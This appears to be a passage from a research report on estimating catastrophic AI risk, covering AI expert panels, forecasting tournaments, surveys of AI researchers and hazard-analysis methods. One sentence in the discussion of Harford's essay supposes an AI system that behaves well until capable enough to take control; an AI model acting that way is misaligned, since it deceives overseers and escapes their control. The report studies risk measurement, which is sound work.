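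In the ransomware model, errors in the ten factors seem more likely to be in the same direction than independent. Each expert estimated every factor from scores on the same two benchmarks. An expert who overrates what a solved benchmark puzzle implies about real attacks will tend to overrate AI's effect on all ten factors, and the pilot's two groups disagreed about what such a puzzle implies. Experts in the same field also read the same threat reports. The correlation between errors is surely below 1, since an expert can overestimate the number of attackers and underestimate the ransom.

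The factor of 14 is also somewhat too high for this model. The model adds two of its ten quantities, the ransom and the cost of recovery, instead of multiplying them, so ten estimates that are all 30% too high would inflate the total by a factor of about 11. And a probability close to 1 can't be overestimated by 30%.

Some errors cancel if researchers report the damage with AI as a multiple of the damage without it, as Murray and colleagues do for most of their results. If they overestimate the number of attackers by 30% in both cases, the multiple doesn't change. But errors in the estimates of how much AI changes each factor don't cancel, and the researchers needed the panel for those estimates.

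### Testing an AI panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether an AI panel can supply numbers for risk models. Their panels had five instances of one language model, each with a persona such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. The panels followed the Delphi method, and another instance summarized the answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz, like Cooke, used test questions with known answers. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks that list the scores of various AI agents, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel to predict it from the rest. The predictions of panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the average of the other agents' scores as the prediction gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

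The panels' estimates weren't just recalled from published results. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On the third, Cybench, the models did much worse when asked to recall the scores without context, with average errors of 13 and 19 points.

When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation between guessed and true scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on the Cybench benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Guessing near the average would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, so the guess is lowest when the true score is highest.

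Lorenz and Fritz treat this collapse as evidence in favor of the panel, because a good estimator should get worse when it loses relevant information. That is fair, but restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark hardly helped. A panel that knows an agent's name can place it between a slightly stronger related agent and a slightly weaker one. It has no comparable reference points for estimating how many criminal groups will use next year's AI. On CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent they were shown, and assessors are usually in that situation with a new frontier model.

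The panelists' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Nobody had told them what percentage of true scores their ranges should contain, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated. A simulation that treated them as 90% ranges would understate the uncertainty in the total.

### AI panels on the same questions as humans

Lorenz and Fritz also gave their panels the questions from both SaferAI studies. On the pilot's questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the more worried human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. The panel's agreement with that group doesn't show that the group was right. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates were about 13 points higher than the more worried group's.

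On the ransomware questions, the AI panels' answers were mostly close to the humans' for probabilities but not for quantities. The table gives the median answers for the highest AI capability level. The last row gives their product, which is only a rough guide because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the product.

| | Baseline | Human panel | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel |
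|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Switching from one language model to the other multiplies the estimated number of attacks by 19. The panelists' reasons don't explain the difference, because both AI panels listed the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. The panels differed only in their estimates of how much growth these limits would allow.

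Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans for both quantities. Lorenz and Fritz found that its estimates generally rose the further it had to extrapolate, while GPT-5.1 was more conservative. A single model therefore tends to err in the same direction on several factors. If one model supplies every number in a risk model, the lower rows of the table of correlated errors apply.

### An ambiguous question

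One quantity in the ransomware study was the average ransom. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The human experts started from $550,000. In both AI panels, four of the five panelists multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing.

Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the panelists' reasoning. The GPT-5.1 panelists wrote out the multiplication in the reasons they submitted. For the Opus 4.1 panelists, it appeared only in the longer record of the model's reasoning, so an analyst who read only their submitted reasons would have missed it. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question and reran it, and all ten panelists' estimates for the lowest capability level were within 6% of $550,000.

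The revision round made the original error worse in one panel. The only Opus panelist that had read the question as intended called its estimate an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were including the chance of payment. Human panels can make both the original mistake and the bad revision. Two human experts also misread a question in the pilot, and the researchers could only discard their answers, whereas Lorenz and Fritz could repeat the whole elicitation. One run of the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

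The low cost also lets analysts update an old study. Lorenz and Fritz used an AI panel to rerun a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, adding at most five years of newer measurements, and the panel's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. This shows that an AI panel responds to new evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount. Those few years of data lowered one estimate for the year 2300 by 20%.

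### Whether personas supply different opinions

Researchers give AI panelists personas to imitate the variety of a human panel, but the personas have little effect. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panelists saw a summary of one another's views, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. In the pilot's task, replacing the five specialists with five generic superforecasters changed the panels' averages by 2 to 3 points.

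Five personas on one model are closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Murray and colleagues found less spread among their AI panelists than among the humans, and suggested that the personas might be too similar. Using several base models adds variety more effectively, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating both the disagreement between models and the spread in the first round as guides to uncertainty. But different models learn from much of the same text, so an error common in that text could appear in all of them.

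AI panels show several of the weaknesses of human judgment. They anchor on any number in the question, give ranges that are too narrow, and shift their estimates toward the group's. But they don't always err in the same direction as people or as each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more conservative than the human experts about attackers and attempts, and Opus 4.1 was less conservative. An analyst who knew only that a panel consisted of language models couldn't tell whether to adjust its estimates up or down.

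An AI panel makes biases easier to measure. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format of its question about extinction, it had to survey people again. An analyst could ask an AI panel for the same probability twice, once as a percentage and once as odds, without the panel having any memory of its first answer. The analyst could also vary the examples in the question separately from its format.

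### Forecasting the outcomes of real events

Evidence from forecasting tournaments is more favorable to AI, and it changed quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

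*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that "parity" on ForecastBench means human and AI results are statistically indistinguishable. It likens the tournaments to exhibition matches. The forecaster thinks AI's main advantage is speed, because it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis that would take a person a week. Much of that advantage disappears when an event has no history, because there are no frequencies to look up.

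Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a panel supplying numbers to a risk model has to estimate how likely one step is if the previous one succeeds, and how much that changes if the attacker has AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. Questions about cause and effect are harder still, because nobody can observe the same year with and without AI. The institute is measuring performance on them with a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed.

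According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. Training on the same record could cause this kind of error. It affects AI risk models directly, because the damage they predict depends on how capable AI becomes.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September 2026, publishes AI-generated forecasts of catastrophe. Each week, each of four leading language models searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and AIRO takes the median forecast.

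The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The AI models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A human expert panel had given a lower figure, 2%, for a similar question.

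The four models are GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The rules allow only one model per family, but two companies made all four. The models also have access to the same published estimates of AI risk, including surveys of human experts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four forecasters with different training and sources.

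AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. When the models assumed that AI capabilities six months later would be at the high end of their own forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. Because these estimates are conditional, the tournament results support them less than they support the dashboard's forecasts on simpler questions.

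Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that setting a deadline and waiting, the usual way to check a forecast, doesn't work well for human extinction. He sees an advantage in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, starting at about a thousand lives or a billion pounds, because people can observe these losses and may learn something about the larger risks. For instance, if smaller disasters turn out to be much more common than the models predicted, that would be a reason to raise the estimates for larger disasters that could happen in the same way. The check is weaker for a catastrophe with different causes, such as an AI system that behaves well until it is capable enough to take control.

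## Surveys of experts on catastrophic AI risk

Experts contributing to a risk model estimate the probability of each step leading to a catastrophe, whereas most surveys collect estimates only for the catastrophe as a whole. The survey answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question and whom they ask.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analyzed 1,580 after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

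In the best-known question, researchers estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, so the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 25.

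The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but opinion may have changed much less. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across three wordings. If many respondents choose round numbers, a small shift in their answers can move the median straight from 5% to 10%, because it reaches 10% once half of them give at least that figure. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

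Nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, their share among everyone invited would be about 34% instead of 51%. If they were three times as likely, it would still be 26%, and a bias that large seems unlikely in a survey with the neutral name "Expert Survey on Progress in AI". The survey covers only people who publish at those six venues, though. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish there less and less, so the sample probably includes too few of them.

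### How much the wording matters

The same survey asked in two ways when machines would be able to do people's work. Researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every occupation by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts is not sure why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also reports a gap of more than 69 years in the 2023 survey.

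Part of the difference may arise because "every task" brings to mind things computers already do well, while "every occupation" brings to mind nurses and plumbers. The analysts' choices also affect the dates. Each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment. But if analysts treat both questions the same way, curve fitting is unlikely to create a gap of half a century.

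AI Impacts tests its survey questions on people who think aloud as they answer. According to its *FAQ*, it also keeps asking similar questions in several ways because earlier respondents proved sensitive to wording. In 2023 it gave some respondents a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. The main version has no deadline, so someone who answers 10% could be thinking of this decade or of the next millennium.

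Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics of the 2023 survey who objected that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The experiments on listed and unlisted possibilities give this objection some support, because people tend to judge a possibility as more probable when it is named. Portfolio describes a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern they liked, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two results give very different impressions of what AI researchers think, but they are compatible, since a person can put extinction at 10% and still worry more about something more likely.

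### How much the sample matters

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people attending a Harvard event about this risk. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' main one. Their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience doesn't account for the whole difference, because the organizers also added a remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later. But it probably accounts for most of the difference, because people who attend an event on AI and extinction usually care about the subject already.

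Agreement can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave a median of 10% on the AI Impacts question, but their training data presumably included text about the surveys, so their answers may not be independent evidence.

### The MIT Delphi study

AI Impacts asked each person once, but Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study took its 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of published AI risks. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and again in November. The survey form showed them their own earlier answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. In all, 214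 experts completed the three rounds.

For each category, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy. Assuming organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance in 18 of the 24 categories. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. Both fell to 12% when the experts instead assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", but every category was still at 5% or more.

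These figures don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 85%. If they tended to happen together, it could be barely higher than 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for this overall chance, and they warn against inferring that the experts thought at least one catastrophe was likely.

Experts rated only the categories they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about their own specialty. They also recruited some of the panel through a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through other participants, 20% completed the survey.

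The order changed when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in the severity ratings from experts who knew that category. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may stand out more to them, or that the severity scale did not capture something the experts cared about.

### Why 10% and 0.3% can both be expert estimates

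The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round with a question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The panel put the probability of AI causing such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

| | MIT Delphi study | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
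|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm | The death of more than 10% of the world's population |
| Cause | One of 24 categories of AI risk at a time | AI as a whole |
| Period | Five years from September 2025 | To 2030 |
| Estimate | At least 10% in 18 categories | 0.3% |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 33, even though a catastrophe from AI as a whole should be more likely than one from a single category. The different definitions of catastrophe can explain most of this gap. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, or 800 times the MIT study's threshold. If every tenfold increase in deaths made an event 3.3 times less likely, that difference alone would reduce 10% to 0.3%. Nobody knows how quickly the likelihood falls for AI, but this rate doesn't seem extreme.

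The financial threshold for a catastrophe is lower still. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because testers pointed out that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. Losses of $10 billion a year would total $50 billion over five years, which is half the amount that counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. The scale had no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" ended at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion, so an expert who expected such a loss had to round it up or down.

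The response format may have raised the MIT figures as well. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly, which puts 20% on catastrophe. If a quarter of the experts did this and the rest gave 1%, the average would be almost 6%, enough to put every category above 5%. The median would be only 1%, but Saeri and colleagues report averages. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean and median differed by a factor of three. Only an experiment with different formats could show whether the MIT experts did spread their points evenly.

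The third possible explanation is who was asked. In the institute's 2022 tournament, which used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the panel, specialists gave a median of 0.35% by 2030 and superforecasters 0.01%. The choice of group can therefore change the estimate by as much as the whole gap between the MIT study and the panel. But the specialists' 0.35% is close to the panel's 0.3%, which suggests that experts asked about the deaths of hundreds of millions of people give low probabilities for 2030, whoever recruits them. The match could be a coincidence, because the two estimates were made years apart and AI changed a great deal in between. The definition probably accounts for most of the gap, with the format and the self-selected sample adding to it.

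The experts who gave estimates of "10%" and "0.3%" for AI catastrophe were mostly answering different questions, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate their disagreement. Even survey organizers can misinterpret the answers to their own questions. The institute first reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, then corrected the report after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question didn't support this reading.

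### When the question is the same and people still disagree

Some disagreements remain when everyone answers the same question. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were skeptical of existential risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They took part in what the institute calls an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25% (Lohn, 2026, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*). The institute had chosen people for their opposing views, so the gap between their estimates doesn't measure disagreement among experts in general.

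Weeks of reading and argument changed the estimates little. The skeptics' median rose to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell to 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their revisions to the arguments. Misunderstanding therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. The concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

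The two groups gave much closer estimates when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. They seem to have disagreed mainly about how soon AI could do this much damage and how complete the damage would be, which is still a large disagreement for a government that has to decide what to do this decade.

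### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on these numbers. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, republished in 2026, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic. One is induction from past cases, as when an insurer looks up the accidents of similar drivers. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

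A deductive estimate comes from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly this way because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but nobody has such a theory of how AI and society will develop. That leaves subjective estimates, which the surveys collect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that quoting them serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

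Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and it owes those people a reason they could accept. An expert estimate of 10% is a poor reason if the experts can't explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

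The philosopher Huw Price had already answered much of this argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which first appeared in 2023. He points out that risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgments. When a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options, and choosing it also relies on a view of the risk. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned about the seals in its booster rockets. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but NASA should have listened. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated about 1 in 100.

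Price is right that a government can't avoid the judgment by refusing to put a number on it, but this doesn't make a survey's median a good number. Unlike the survey respondents, the Challenger engineers had designed the part they were worried about and could say how it would fail.

How much the dispute matters depends on the decision. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. The skeptics' 0.1% is 10,000 times that, so anyone who accepts the limit should want the risk reduced whichever group is right. A light precaution, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, might be worthwhile at either 0.1% or 25%. The surveys are of little help in deciding whether to ban further development, which might be worthwhile at 25% but not at 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's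 argument is therefore strongest against burdensome policies that depend on a particular number, and weak against policies that make sense across the whole range.

### Belief and plausibility

Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that a Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of AI causing humanity's downfall by 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it was low, and a third group said that too little is known to make an estimate. An average leaves out the third group's answer and hides how unsure the others are, which can matter as much as their disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts across all its questions to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

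Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording ignorance separately. He imagines a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and asks how likely the next roll is to show a star.

- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.
- Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree 1/6. Lohn calls this the belief.
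- Two of the six sides are known to be blank, so as many as four could have stars. The plausibility of a star is 4/6.

The difference between belief and plausibility is 3/6, the share of the die that nobody has seen. If the person turned the die over and looked, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

For AI risk, Lohn proposes that each expert divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. If the expert has to give a single probability, Lohn calculates it as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. A probability of 25% could come from an expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and no ignorance, or from one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The second expert knows almost nothing, but a policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell which of the two gave it.

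Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could even have had the same belief:

| | C (belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

In this version, the two groups see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Their plausibilities differ by only a factor of two. Lohn supplied these numbers himself, though, and he thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their levels of belief differ too. Nobody asked the participants the extra questions that would settle this.

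Combining the judgments of several experts is harder. Suppose one expert assigns a belief of 15% to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the standard method, Dempster's rule, gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and a plausibility of 100%. If they instead represent belief that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. In that second case, an alternative, Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. The analyst's assumptions can therefore change the combined belief by a factor of about ten.

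Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. Ten experts who were each 15% certain and otherwise ignorant would produce a combined belief of 80%, even if they had all read the same few articles. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. Such a method is almost always the safer choice for AI because experts' errors tend to be correlated.

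Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results, and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable". Experts have also had more practice with probabilities than with belief and plausibility. The benefit is mainly in communication, because an expert who thinks a catastrophe can't be ruled out, but sees little evidence that it will happen, can say both instead of choosing a number that will mislead someone.

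The method partly allows for unlisted causes. An expert who suspects that AI could lead to extinction in ways nobody has thought of can assign that suspicion to ignorance, which raises the plausibility of extinction. How much to assign is still a guess, because nobody knows how many possibilities there are with AI, whereas the person with the die knows that exactly three sides are hidden.

Experts also need a defined outcome before they can assess the evidence for and against it. The MIT study included a category for the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on its severity scale applied to AI systems themselves. The experts found the category hard to rate and interpreted it in different ways, and Saeri and colleagues left its ratings out of their main figures. Asking for belief and plausibility wouldn't have solved this, because the experts had no agreed outcome to judge.

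## Hazard lists compared with each other and with later accidents

An expert panel can put numbers only on dangers that somebody has named, so it matters how many a careful team fails to name. In a real assessment, unlike in the car experiment, nobody knows which dangers have been missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes two ways to test a hazard-finding method without that knowledge. Researchers can compare its results with those of another method or with the accidents that happen over the system's lifetime.

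### Two teams, one system

Engineers have several structured ways to look for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask how each component or step could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guide words such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to each part of a design and ask what would happen if it deviated from its intended behavior in that way. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer method, treats an accident as a loss of control. Analysts ask what would happen if each command in the system were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. The structure of these methods should make the results depend less on who does the analysis.

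*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the risks that two groups listed for a London clinic service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same diagram of the clinic's work and had the same facilitators. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on a structured form of brainstorming and listed 61. Only 16 of the FMEA group's risks had a full match on the brainstorming group's list, and another 14 had a partial match.

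The groups also disagreed about serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to pursue. None of the 12 had a full match on the other group's list, and seven had no match at all.

Investigations of earlier incidents had identified poor communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it because the diagram covered only work under the service's own control. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, then set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure. Assessors who work through a taxonomy of AI hazards could likewise drop a good idea because it doesn't fit the taxonomy.

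Other comparisons found more agreement. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), one team applied HAZOP and another applied STPA to driverless vehicles that move containers around a port. The teams found mostly similar scenarios, but the paper gives no counts, and the teams had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on a description of the system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also describes the two methods' results as similar. FMEA produced 21 hazards for a car's collision-avoidance system and STPA produced 22, but only 13 of the 30 distinct hazards were on both lists.

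Using the same method doesn't guarantee agreement either. *PHAs at Identical Plants* (Schmidt and Herbig, 2019) compared HAZOPs from industrial sites that ran nominally identical processes and found that a hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the plants, since Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge that supposedly identical plants are rarely identical in fact.

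*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment with 21 students in which STPA led to more distinct safety requirements than FMEA or fault trees, though it took beginners longer. A longer list can still have large gaps, so this result alone isn't enough reason to choose STPA. A better reason is that STPA covers a kind of accident HAZOP tends to leave out. Heikkilä and colleagues explain that HAZOP assumes a system working as intended is safe, while STPA lets analysts consider a system that does what its designers wanted and still causes harm. This difference is serious for AI, because a model can cause harm by following a criminal's instructions without malfunctioning.

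### Estimating what both teams missed

Analysts can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many hazards are on neither. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 25, with 15 in common. Together they know of 40. The second team found 15 of the first team's 30, which is half. If it also found half of all the hazards that exist, its 25 are half of the total, so the total is 50 and ten hazards are still missing. This is the capture-recapture method:

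estimated total = (hazards on list A × hazards on list B) / hazards on both lists

Even if the teams work independently, chance makes the estimate rough. In this example, a 95% range is about 40 to 60. Software engineers use the same method to decide when to stop inspecting a document for errors. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

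In *Measuring Hazard Identification* (2006), Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied the method to two contractors competing to supply the British defense ministry with the same equipment. Halfway through the design phase, each contractor's list lacked hazards that seem obvious in hindsight. For example, only one listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. The lists overlapped much more by the end. The table compares these results with those of the car and clinic studies, and with those of a study in which two hospital teams used FMEA to examine how staff give two antibiotics.

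| System | List A | List B | On both | Known in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin clinic | 72 | 61 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
| Hospital antibiotics | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Collision avoidance | 21 | 22 | 13 | 30 | 36 |
| Defense equipment, halfway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 |
| Defense equipment, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

The defense lists probably improved less than the last two rows suggest. The halfway lists included hazards of some optional features that the ministry later dropped, and without those hazards the halfway estimate was about 68. The auditor who compared the final lists was also not the one who compared the halfway lists. Deciding whether "human error" on one list matches "inadequate training" on another takes judgment, and a more lenient auditor would find more overlap in the same two lists.

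These decisions can change the estimate a lot. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the clinic had 190 risks. The same formula gives about 150 if partial matches count fully and about 260 if they don't count at all.

A bigger problem is that some hazards are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 80 hazards. Twenty are in every textbook, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of these. The other 60 are obscure, and each team has a 20% chance of finding any one of them. On average, each team will find 30 hazards, 18 from the textbooks and 12 obscure ones. The two lists will have an average of 18.6 hazards in common, about 16 of them from the textbooks. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18.6, or about 48, when the real total is 80.

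This error is larger when the teams have the same training, because they find the same hazards easy to spot. If their training left out a whole category of hazards, none of these would appear on either list, and the estimate would be the same however many there were. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if a security team and a biology team each keep to their own subject, so that their lists have little overlap. When both teams try to cover everything, though, it is best to treat the estimate as a minimum.

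With AI panels, the formula is likely to give an especially low estimate of the number of missing hazards. Five instances of one language model would probably produce nearly the same list, which would put the estimate close to zero. Teams with different professions, employers and sources would give a more useful figure.

An accurate count of the missing hazards would still not show how severe they are. The defense contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had both found, but they rated two hazards at opposite extremes, with one contractor choosing "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found that most of the large gaps were explained by differences between the designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials.

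### What lists of AI risks leave out

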